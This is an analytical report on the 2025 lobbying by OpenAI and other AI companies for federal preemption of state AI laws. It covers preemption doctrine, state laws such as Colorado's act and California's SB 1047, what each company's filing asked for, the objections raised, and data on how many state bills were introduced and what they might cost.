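# The 2025 push by OpenAI and other AI companies for federal preemption of state AI laws

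## State AI laws and the White House request for comments in early 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI responded to a White House request for comments by asking the Trump administration to back a federal override of state AI laws. Google, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several business groups made similar requests that month in their own responses. OpenAI argued that a patchwork of differing state laws would hold American companies back in a race with China. Critics replied that Congress had passed no general AI rules, so the companies were in effect asking for no binding rules.

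### How federal law displaces state law

A company that does business in Colorado has to obey both federal and Colorado law. Where the two conflict, federal law prevails because the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution makes it "the supreme Law of the Land". Lawyers call this displacement of state law federal preemption. It can be express or implied, as Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), attorneys at the Congressional Research Service, explain in *Federal Preemption*.

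In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it overrides, and the reach of the override depends heavily on the wording. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline, and the Supreme Court read those words broadly enough to stop a state from regulating airline fare advertising. The federal railroad safety statute is narrower, displacing a state's rules only once there is a federal regulation "covering the subject matter". After a collision at a crossing, the Court blocked the claim that the train had gone too fast, because federal speed limits covered that subject, but allowed the claim about inadequate warning devices. Congress can also add a savings clause, which shields particular kinds of state law from the override.

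Implied preemption needs no such clause, because a court infers it from the structure and purpose of a federal statute. A court may find it where federal regulation of a field is so thorough that it leaves the states no room, as with nuclear safety. It may also do so where a company cannot comply with both federal and state rules, or where the state's rule is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to do. Adkins and colleagues note that the Court has found such an obstacle where state law frustrated a uniform national system of regulation. The AI companies wanted that uniformity, but the argument works only if Congress has adopted a national system.

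Courts also often start from a presumption against preemption. They assume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' "historic police powers", the general power to protect health, safety and welfare, unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". Much state AI law falls under these powers. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) lists consumer protection, civil rights enforcement and election integrity among the fields that states have long governed. But the presumption is weaker than it sounds. In 2000 the Supreme Court declined to apply it to maritime commerce, which the federal government had long regulated. In 2009 the Court applied it to drug labels, even though the federal government had regulated them for more than a century. A 2016 decision then suggested that the presumption does not apply at all where a statute has an express preemption clause, and federal appeals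 courts have since disagreed about how far that goes. For AI, the presumption would probably matter most if Congress passed a vaguely worded law.

Hung thinks courts might resist a federal law that forbids state AI rules and puts nothing in their place, especially if it kept states from carrying out their traditional responsibilities. The airline statute is a fairly good reason to doubt this. In that act, Congress largely deregulated domestic air travel and barred states from filling the gap, and the Supreme Court enforced that bar. The parallel is imperfect because federal aviation safety rules stayed in force. Congress also may regulate private parties but may not give orders to states. The Court reconciled the airline clause with this principle by reading it as a right of airlines to operate free of all but certain federal constraints. A clause on AI would also have to be readable as a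 right of AI companies.

A federal agency has much less room than Congress to override state law. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986). The Federal Communications Commission had set rules for how telephone companies write off the cost of their equipment, and in 1983 it ruled that these also bound state regulators when they set prices for calls within a state. The Court reversed because Congress had expressly denied the commission jurisdiction over service within a state. Justice William Brennan wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it some. In *City of New York v. FCC* (1988), the Court held that regulations with proper statutory authority count among the "Laws of the United States" and can override state law.

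The president generally cannot preempt state law by executive order either. As Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an executive order is a directive to the executive branch. A president can use one to announce policy goals and tell officials what to do. So when the companies wrote to the White House in March 2025, it could recommend what they wanted and lobby for it, but could not enact it.

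### Laws on the use of AI and laws on frontier models

Members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence" since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defense bills. The most expansive, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, set up offices and committees to coordinate federal research. None of the laws gave any agency broad authority over how companies develop or use AI. General laws against fraud or discrimination still applied to AI products, and opponents of new regulation often argued that these were enough.

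States had begun to regulate AI, and hundreds of bills were pending in March 2025. Most existing state laws dealt with particular uses of AI. Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in May 2024, was the most ambitious. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), Oliver Roberts, a law professor who favors preemption, described it as the first comprehensive state AI law. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which make or weigh heavily in decisions about matters such as a person's job, loan, housing or medical care. Companies that build or deploy these systems must take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers must also assess the system's impact, tell people when it plays a part in a decision about them, and give those they turn down a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal. Only the state attorney general can enforce the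 act. As passed, it was to take effect in February 2026, so it was not yet binding in March 2025, and a state task force had just recommended clarifying it.

Other states were considering the same model. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in February 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March. A Texas legislator had introduced another that Roberts thought would be among the most restrictive in the country. Laws on deepfakes were narrower and far more common. A deepfake is a picture, video or recording, made or altered with AI, that falsely shows someone saying or doing something. State deepfake laws mostly cover sexual images and deceptive election material, and they mainly impose duties on the people who make or spread the fakes.

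California's SB 1047 instead imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, regardless of how the models were later used. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale within reach of only a handful of companies, including OpenAI. Before training began, a developer needed a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely, according to the bill's text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Developers would also have to publish how they planned to test for the risk of critical harm, the law firm Pillsbury noted. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists annual audits and a duty to report safety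 incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could sue over grave harms, such as a chemical or biological weapon made with a model's help or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill put some duties on firms that rent out computing power for training and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee these requirements.

California's legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024. If it had become law, it would have joined Colorado's act as a second "de facto standard" for the country while Congress did not act, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. Developers train a frontier model once and then sell access to it everywhere, so one large state's conditions on training would have shaped the product in every state.

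OpenAI opposed the bill. In August 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. The company made a similar argument to the White House seven months later. Eight Democratic members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and he did on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California (Office of the Governor of California, 2024).

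Newsom objected mainly that the bill would have put strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. The bill would not have covered smaller, specialized systems, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his worry that the public would get a "false sense of security". His argument favors regulating AI by use, roughly as Colorado had done. It gives little support to the view that states should stay out, and he added that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress failed to act. By March 2025, legislators in California and New York had new frontier bills before them, but no state had a frontier safety law in force, so the companies' request for protection in this area concerned only future laws.

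Roberts suggested a targeted form of preemption based on the distinction between development and use. Federal law would govern the training, testing and deployment of frontier models, while states would keep control of uses such as AI in job interviews. He conceded that the categories would be hard to define neatly, and existing laws illustrate the difficulty. Colorado's act regulates use but also puts duties on developers. California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, requires developers to disclose what data they train on and applies to models far below the frontier.

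### Executive Order 14179 and the AI Safety Institute

Meanwhile, the federal government was removing what little AI regulation it had. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had used emergency production powers to make companies report to the government on the training and testing of certain powerful models. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the reporting requirement lapsed. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It set a policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance" and gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. It also required them to review all actions agencies had taken under Biden's order, and required the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered the new policy. The order does not mention state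 law.

This put the survival of the AI Safety Institute in question. The Biden administration had created the institute inside the Commerce Department to test AI models for dangerous abilities. It relied on voluntary agreements and could not block a model's release. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic had both agreed in August 2024 to give it access to new models before and after release. In January 2025 it published draft guidance for developers on preventing the misuse of their models, work that came directly from the order Trump revoked days later. No statute had established the institute, so the new administration could reshape or close it without asking Congress. Its director left in February. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the administration had "gutted" the institute through mass firings by mid-March, but gives no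 figures. OpenAI nonetheless suggested that a "reimagined" institute could run the voluntary partnership it was proposing.

### The request for information

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for ideas for the AI Action Plan through a request for information, which does not bind the government to act on the comments it receives. The request appeared on 6 February 2025 as the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), with a deadline of 15 March. OSTP asked which policy actions should have the highest priority. It listed about twenty possible topics, including chips, data centers, energy, export controls and intellectual property, and encouraged people to propose concrete measures. The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025)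 described the request as a chance for the American people to share their ideas.

The notice does not mention state law or preemption. The closest item on the list is "risks, regulation and governance", and the burdens that OSTP complained of in the background section came from Biden's order, which was federal. The companies raised state laws themselves. OSTP accepted comments on any relevant AI policy topic, and OpenAI's complaint about "overly burdensome state laws" closely resembles OSTP's statement that the plan should keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. A bipartisan House task force had already written in December 2024 that Congress could preempt state AI laws. Before the companies wrote, Vice President JD Vance had also told a summit in Paris on 11 February that the coming plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime".

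The notice limited each person or organization to one response of at most 15 pages, so the companies had to choose what to prioritize. Responses were not offers that the government could accept to form a binding contract, so OpenAI's proposed exchange of cooperation for relief from state laws was a policy suggestion that committed neither side. Respondents also had to agree that the government could reuse their text in the plan "without attribution". A company's influence is therefore hard to trace, because a passage in the plan that resembles its filing would not credit the company, and several respondents may have asked for the same thing.

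OpenAI published its proposals on 13 March, two days before the deadline. On 24 April the White House announced that it had released more than 10,000 comments. NITRD, the federal office that collected them, reports 10,068 on its *Comments Received* page (2025), excluding duplicates and submissions that did not respond to the request. State, local and tribal governments could comment on the same terms as the companies.

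## What OpenAI, Google and others asked for, and the objections

### The exchange OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's 15-page letter of 13 March has five chapters of proposals, the first of which is about preemption. In just over a page, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. Companies would give the government "learnings and access, where appropriate", and in exchange the government would relieve them of state regulation.

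The Commerce Department would oversee the partnership, working with the president's "AI Czar" and perhaps acting through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Lehane called this a "front door" to the federal government. A company would deal with a single office, which would draw on expertise from the national security and economic agencies.

Under Lehane's proposal, companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". They would keep the government informed about the risks of AI and about new capabilities useful to the country, and federal agencies would set up secure sites for testing. The office would also check foreign models for back doors and coordinate technical standards for protecting frontier models against national security risks. Lehane did not say exactly what companies would share, which models they would have to submit, how long before release, or what would happen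 if a test revealed a serious danger.

Under Lehane's proposal, the government would give companies tools and classified intelligence to deal with threats such as Chinese economic espionage and the use of their models in cyberattacks. Companies would also get "glide paths" to government contracts, including national security work, strong protection for any information they shared, and "liability protections including preemption" from certain state regulations. "Including" suggests that Lehane had other liability protections in mind, but he named none.

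Any American AI company could join OpenAI's plan, from start-ups to the largest developers, but only "participating companies" would get the liability protections. A state safety law could therefore bind one developer but not its competitor. Preemption does not usually work this way. The airline statute, for instance, protects every airline, whether or not it does anything for the government.

Lehane also described the state rules in two different ways. At the start of the chapter, he offered cooperation in exchange for relief from the "781 and counting" AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. At the end, he asked for preemption only of state regulations "that focus on frontier model security", giving California's vetoed SB 1047 as his example. The first description covers a bill on deepfakes or biased hiring software, but the second does not. Read strictly, neither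 covers Colorado's act, because it dates from 2024 and deals with discrimination.

OpenAI was probably asking for the narrow version, which appears in the list of things the partnership would do. Lehane also called the whole framework "tightly-scoped". OpenAI may have cited the 781 bills mainly to show the size of the problem. But readers could easily take the request more broadly. Oliver Roberts, who defended it in Bloomberg Government, wrote that federal preemption could eliminate the pending bills "instantly".

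In the letter's fifth footnote, Lehane conceded that preempting "existing or prospective state laws" would require an act of Congress. He attached the footnote to the sentence about the front door rather than to the request for preemption at the end of the chapter. The administration could set up an office and share intelligence largely on its own authority, but it could not grant the exemption that companies would receive in exchange for cooperating. Companies that began cooperating at once would have had to trust Congress to grant it later.

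Lehane put the bargain more bluntly in an interview published the same day in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025). He said part of the incentive for letting the institute review a company's models ought to be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff", and that state rules would be nowhere near as good as federal ones. But the letter contains no federal rules that a company would have to follow.

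### How state laws were supposed to help China

OpenAI justified the request mainly by pointing to China. Lehane listed four strategic advantages that China had: its power to marshal resources, its Belt and Road infrastructure program abroad, its freedom to train AI on copyrighted work, and US state AI laws. He called the last of these "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that Chinese companies would gain from rules that in practice bound only their American competitors.

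According to Lehane, states were considering laws that covered the whole industry, some of them modeled on the European Union's. He argued that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, so American developers would bear compliance costs that their Chinese competitors escaped. They might also end up with less or worse training data. The American lead was "not wide" and was narrowing, he said, so even a modest handicap could matter. His evidence about the lead was R1, a recent model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which he rated as at best equal to several American models.

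The claim about enforcement is plausible, because DeepSeek gave R1 away and a state attorney general has little power over a foreign company whose model anyone can download. But Lehane hedged the claim about harm to American companies, writing that state laws "could" impose burdens that "may" hinder competitiveness, and he cited no American developer that a state law had slowed down. A binding federal law would also burden American companies and fail to reach Chinese ones. Competition with China is therefore a reason to have fewer rules at any level, and the case for one national rule over many state rules has to depend on the burden of complying with differing state laws.

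Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*. It argued that American developers who have to spend heavily on complying with a patchwork of state laws will build less competitive products, and that users will then get their AI from other countries, possibly including China and Russia. It said start-ups would suffer most. This argument depends on compliance costs being large enough to make products noticeably worse, not on whether a state can enforce its laws against DeepSeek.

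### What the other filings asked for

The exchange was OpenAI's own idea. Google asked for preemption on the same day but offered nothing in return. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) urged the administration to support federal legislation to prevent a patchwork of state laws, "especially for frontier AI development". It also recommended voluntary government testing of frontier models for major risks, but did not tie the testing to an exemption from state laws.

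Google's request may also have been wider than OpenAI's. In the executive summary of its filing, Google asked for preemption of state laws "on frontier AI development", but in the body it extended this to laws "that affect frontier AI models". A state rule on hiring software or companion chatbots affects a frontier model whenever the product runs on one. Google also asked the administration to support a national approach to privacy. It promised that preemption would produce a "unified national framework" focused on national security, but specified no duties for developers. For particular uses of AI, it preferred existing sector rules, with new intervention only where "demonstrably necessary".

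Andreessen Horowitz objected to both state and federal rules on model development. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) wrote that the federal government should lead in regulating a national market for AI models, while states police harmful conduct within their borders, a division close to the one Roberts proposed. But they also argued that the law should punish harmful uses and leave development alone. They compared this to computers, which the law lets people build as they like but not use to hurt someone. They thought complex reporting rules would favor the largest companies, because some start-ups have no lawyer on staff. If Congress had followed this advice, there would have been very few rules on training or testing.

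Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, compared 45 of the filings in detail and found that Meta called for federal preemption to avoid an "unworkable regulatory environment" of divergent state laws. Meta complained of compliance costs and lost innovation, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*, which also lists Uber and the bank JPMorgan Chase among the supporters of preemption. Most of Meta's filing, however, defended open models, which anyone can download and adapt.

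Carvão and colleagues also count the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, among the supporters. Both combined preemption with voluntary frameworks that would vary with the risk of each use. In its letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) referred to an earlier proposal to list existing laws before filling any gaps, because many uses of AI were already regulated.

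The industry was not fully united. In its March filing, *Request for Information on an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Hedger, 2025), NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, asked for preemption of state privacy laws only. It proposed replacing them with its model privacy bill, which would let people see and delete their data and opt out of its sale. Both federal agencies and state attorneys general could enforce the bill. On AI itself, NetChoice relied on existing law, including state consumer protection and civil rights law. By October, NetChoice (2025) was warning of a "fractured, 50-state patchwork of AI laws" and "impossible compliance burdens".

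Anthropic did not ask for relief from state AI laws. Anthropic (2025) mentioned state governments only as partners in speeding up permits for energy projects and data centers. Like OpenAI, it wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute, but OpenAI treated federal testing as grounds for an exemption from state safety rules, while Anthropic thought it could become the basis for a federal rule. Anthropic wrote that the government should first build the capacity to test powerful models, and that if the evidence then showed critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems".

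| Organization | State laws to displace | Federal rule in their place | Offered in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rules on frontier model security; elsewhere, relief from 781 pending bills | Voluntary testing and technical standards | Information and access to models |
| Google | Laws that affect frontier models; fragmented privacy laws | A national framework with unspecified duties; a national approach to privacy | Nothing |
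| Andreessen Horowitz | Regulation of model development | Federal leadership, with existing laws against harmful use | Nothing |
| Meta | Divergent AI laws | A national framework | Nothing reported |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Business Roundtable | The patchwork of AI laws | Voluntary frameworks based on risk | Nothing reported |
| NetChoice (March) | Privacy laws | A national privacy law | Nothing |
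| Anthropic | None | Required testing, if evidence shows critical risks | No exchange proposed |

### Objections and replies

Carvão and colleagues call preemption a "defining fault line" between industry and civil society. Civil society groups tended to welcome state experiments with AI laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted with approval that state legislatures had "begun to grapple with questions of fairness and legal compliance".

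OpenAI's plan was most open to criticism over what would replace the state rules. A company in the partnership would have had none of the duties in SB 1047, such as audits and incident reports, unless it accepted them voluntarily. Lehane had written earlier in the letter that developers should follow "common-sense technical standards" and be "held accountable when they don't", but the chapter on preemption contains no way to hold them accountable.

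The gap would have been even larger if Congress had adopted the broad version, because the partnership dealt with national security and many of the 781 bills covered other issues. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, urged the White House to address "current, ongoing risks" such as privacy harms and discrimination as well as catastrophic ones, according to IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*. A federal office that tests whether AI models can aid cyberattacks would not help a person rejected for a job by biased software.

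The companies' best reply is that existing law already covers much of this. Hedger pointed out that the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act forbid discriminatory decisions whatever technology a company uses, and that the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive AI products. This is a fairly good answer for discrimination and fraud, although Colorado's act would have added impact assessments and a right to appeal. But OpenAI named frontier safety rules as the target for preemption, and the answer is poor there because no federal statute required developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release.

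Some supporters of federal action wanted national standards for AI. The General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of another venture capital firm, asked for a law that "sets a national standard and preempts state laws". IAPP reports that the American Bankers Association wanted federal legislation partly because companies without standards would scramble like "crabs in a bucket". Andreessen Horowitz's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* later called on Congress to write a framework that protects individuals and families. Despite these requests, Congress could preempt state laws first and leave the standard for later.

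Companies could also stop cooperating whenever they liked. OpenAI already had an agreement with the AI Safety Institute without any exemption from state law, so it was partly asking for a reward for something it already did. And an exemption written into law could easily have outlasted the weakened institute that was supposed to do the testing.

OpenAI could answer that only participating companies would get the exemption, so a company that left would presumably lose it, along with its access to classified intelligence. The exemption might also attract developers that had not signed an agreement with the institute. Congress could make this argument much stronger by specifying what companies must share and ending the exemption for any that stop sharing it. Lehane proposed no such terms, but his plan doesn't rule them out.

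Some critics thought the companies were simply trying to avoid responsibility. The journalist Casey Newton, in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, described the filings as "long wishlists of risks they do not want to be liable for" and of laws the companies did not want to obey. Newton, who disclosed having a partner who works at Anthropic, gave the example that Google would not want to be responsible if someone used one of its future models to create a new pathogen. Its filing supports this reading, since Google wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users" and made no exception for catastrophes.

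Newton's other evidence is weaker. Newton writes that the word "safety" appears just once in OpenAI's and Google's submissions, but Lehane used it at least three times, once in the name of the institute and twice in a passage about international standards. Even an accurate count would not show much, because both companies discussed biological and cyber risks under the heading of national security.

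Google proposed that whoever has the most control over a step in building or using an AI system should bear legal responsibility for that step. A developer often cannot see what a customer does with its model, so Google would make the customer responsible for most uses. This is reasonable for ordinary misuse, such as a fraud that someone commits with a chatbot. It is less reasonable when a model could help someone make a pathogen, because the developer controls training, decides whether to release the model, and is usually the only party able to test for dangerous abilities beforehand. Google's principle would therefore seem to make developers responsible for that testing, which is roughly what SB 1047 tried to do.

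Companies were not alone in disliking the patchwork of state laws. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer reminded Congress that Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had asked it to preempt state AI laws, including his own state's. Polis thought that Colorado's act would create a "complex compliance regime" and that a patchwork of such laws could deter competition. His request is good evidence that the complaint was more than corporate self-interest. But the Colorado act covers the use of AI in decisions about people, so his support strengthens the case for broad preemption but is of little help in deciding whether states should be free to set safety rules for frontier models.

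## What counts, cost estimates and polls show about the case for preemption

### From 781 bills to two frontier laws

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 144, according to the *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for its clients. Even if all 144 were among the 781 bills that Lehane cited in March 2025, more than four-fifths of the bills he cited would have failed or stalled that year.

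Most of the new laws put no duties on AI companies. MultiState found that 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 put duties only on government bodies, and 27 contained no duties, such as those setting up a task force to study AI. The other 28 put specific duties on private companies that build or use AI, usually in a single industry or for a single purpose. Only two of the new laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were safety laws for frontier developers, or about one for every 600 bills introduced.

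Frontier developers also have to obey some of the other 26 laws. MultiState's list, *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), includes California's rules for companion chatbots, which could apply to products from large developers as well as start-ups. So the narrow version of OpenAI's request, which covered frontier model security, would have displaced two of the year's 28 laws, and a broad version might have displaced most of them.

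The totals depend heavily on what a tracker counts as an AI bill. MultiState includes bills on self-driving cars, facial recognition and state spending on AI education. It also counts some New York measures twice at introduction, because the state often uses a pair of bills to pass one law. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) keeps a similarly broad list. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025) puts the NCSL total for 2025 at 1,033 bills, of which 10.5% concerned private-sector use, while S&P Global cites NCSL for a total of roughly 1,370 by 10 July.

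A narrower definition gives a much smaller number. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counted 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private companies directly or indirectly. It left out bills that mention AI only in passing, updates to criminal law, and subjects such as elections that rarely create duties for AI companies. By October, 11 of the bills had become law and nine were waiting for a governor's decision. Only 2.9% of the 210 fell into the paper's category for frontier and foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on.

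While Congress was debating a moratorium, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, estimated in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills* that about 40% of the bills counted were not really about AI and that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on developers. Applying those proportions to OpenAI's 781 bills leaves about 47. Adler also estimated that about a fifth of state bills become law, which would reduce the 47 to about nine. This calculation is rough because the bills that pass are not a random sample, but nine is probably closer than 781 to the number of new laws that would put specific requirements on developers.

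Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's OSTP, also thought only a few dozen of the 1,000 or more bills were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). His view is somewhat more persuasive because he served in an administration that wanted to limit state AI laws. PYMNTS (2025) gives a much higher figure, about 450 bills aimed at the private sector, but those were also proposals.

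Counts over several years look similar. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33 of them, in 12 states, set rules for developers or deployers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists 27 laws from the same period, in 14 states, that have implications for private developers and deployers. The two lists use different criteria, so their totals are close partly by chance.

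The number of bills grew again in 2026. Legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups. But fewer laws had passed by midyear than a year earlier. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. They came from 29 states, down from 39. The Illinois legislature had passed a frontier safety bill similar to the California and New York laws, and Connecticut had adopted only those laws' protection for whistleblowers.

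The 781 figure therefore greatly overstates how much regulation companies faced. But any count of laws is a poor measure of burden, because one strict law in a large state could cost a developer more than dozens of minor ones.

### What differing laws cost

There is no sound estimate of what differing state AI laws cost companies. The largest figure in the debate, more than $1 trillion over ten years, is a January 2022 estimate for privacy laws from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Fruits, Sperry and Stout, 2025) cited it to the White House as evidence of what premature regulation costs. At least $200 billion of the total would fall on small businesses. The reasoning is that differing definitions of terms such as "consent" force companies to run a separate compliance system for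 each state.

This is weak evidence about AI laws. An estimate made in 2022 for a decade must be largely a forecast. Privacy laws also apply to ordinary businesses that hold customer data, whereas only a few dozen state AI laws put duties on companies. The International Center for Law & Economics discloses that it takes money from companies, including some with interests in the issues it writes about, though it says those companies' interests fall on both sides.

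*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) reports that complying with the European Union's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 study, published three years before the EU adopted the act. Both figures are upper limits for the cost of one demanding law that applies across the EU, while the companies complained about differences among state laws. To measure the cost of those differences, a study would have to compare the cost of obeying several state laws with the cost of obeying one equally strict federal law.

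Fruits and colleagues argue that costs multiply with the number of states that regulate, and also that developers cannot feasibly train a different model for each state, so one state's rule becomes the national rule. These claims are hard to reconcile for the same law. If a developer has to build its only model to satisfy the strictest state, a similar law in another state adds some paperwork but not a second training run. The cost then depends mostly on the strictest state's requirements, and an equally strict federal law would save fairly little. The remaining objection is democratic, since California's legislators would be setting terms for people in other states who cannot vote them out.

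Companies already have some experience of following the strictest state in privacy law. Twenty states had comprehensive privacy statutes in force by January 2026, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes companies that operate nationally handling them by aligning with California. These companies still have to reconcile twenty definitions of terms such as "sale" and "sensitive data", which takes real work, but much less than running twenty separate systems.

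The frontier safety laws should be easier to comply with together, because there are few of them and New York amended its act to follow California's closely. California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York requires safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours. A developer can meet both requirements by using the shorter deadline wherever it applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended this kind of alignment between states to reduce the burden on developers. OpenAI later endorsed the Illinois bill and, according to Engine, described the result as a few large states setting a de facto national standard. Its support for a third such law suggests it thought developers could comply with all of them.

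Aligning compliance across jurisdictions is harder for companies that sell AI products for regulated uses. Fruits and colleagues give the example of a firm that sells hiring software in New York City, Colorado and California and in 2025 faced three sets of definitions, documents and disclosures. Engine warns that a start-up with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations, but gives no cost figures. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) opposes preemption but concedes that small firms' concerns "may not be baseless". She argues that large companies have the resources to manage differing laws.

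Critics of state AI laws could best show that the patchwork is unworkable by naming laws that contradict each other, as Adler asked them to do in 2025. A pair of laws that no company could obey at once would be a much better argument than the number of bills, even if only two states had legislated.

### State laws and the race with China

State AI laws apply to Chinese companies too. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that California's laws cover any company that makes an AI system available to people in the state, wherever it is headquartered. A Chinese developer that offers a chatbot to Californians therefore has the same duties as an American developer of the same size offering the same product.

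Lehane was probably right that those duties are harder to enforce against Chinese companies, since a state may struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or assets in the United States. The state could still act against an American business that builds a product on a Chinese model, provided its law puts duties on that business. Uneven enforcement harms the American lead only if complying with the rules slows American developers down.

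The timing makes that hard to believe for the period Lehane was writing about. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and the RAISE Act follows a year later, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). DeepSeek released R1, which he cited as evidence that the American lead was narrowing, before any state had a frontier safety law. Companies might have changed their plans in anticipation of such laws, but Lehane named no company that had done so.

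No data link state rules to the size of the American lead, and broad trends, if anything, weigh against Lehane's argument. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) notes that the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. In 2024, private investment in American AI reached about $100 billion, and American funding for generative AI exceeded that of China, the United Kingdom and the EU combined. This doesn't prove that the laws were harmless. Investment might have been higher without them, and most of them probably required little of developers, which makes them a weak test of Lehane's argument.

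Migineishvili and colleagues also give some reason to doubt that states are hostile to AI. They analyzed all 18 reports that state AI committees had published and found that the committees stressed benefits more than risks across economic sectors. But the committees only advise legislatures, and a state that welcomes AI investment can still pass a burdensome law.

### Three studies of the public comments

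The filings from OpenAI and Google were two of more than 10,000. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to sort them. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), 9,313 came from individuals. More than 90% of these were very short and negative, without substantive proposals, and about 95% concerned AI and copyright, often its effects on artists. IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from the 721 submissions it attributed to organizations.

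Compared with other organizations, frontier developers concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. All organizations together made 605 recommendations about gathering evidence of risks, some of which called for required testing of frontier models. IFP grouped the recommendations by topic and gave no separate number for preemption, so its analysis does not show how widely organizations shared the companies' request for preemption.

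IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared 755 comments from organizations with the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025. That number excludes the submissions, out of 10,068, that IFP counted as coming from individuals. IAPP found that the plan reflected common requests for AI education, data centers and energy, and cooperation between government and industry. The plan left out common requests for copyright guidance, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI.

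IAPP discussed the plan's measures against state AI laws among the ideas that departed from the main themes of the comments. This suggests that preemption was more of a priority for the administration and a group of companies than for organizations in general. This evidence is limited because IAPP described trends without counting how many organizations took each position. The comparison also can't show whether the companies persuaded the White House.

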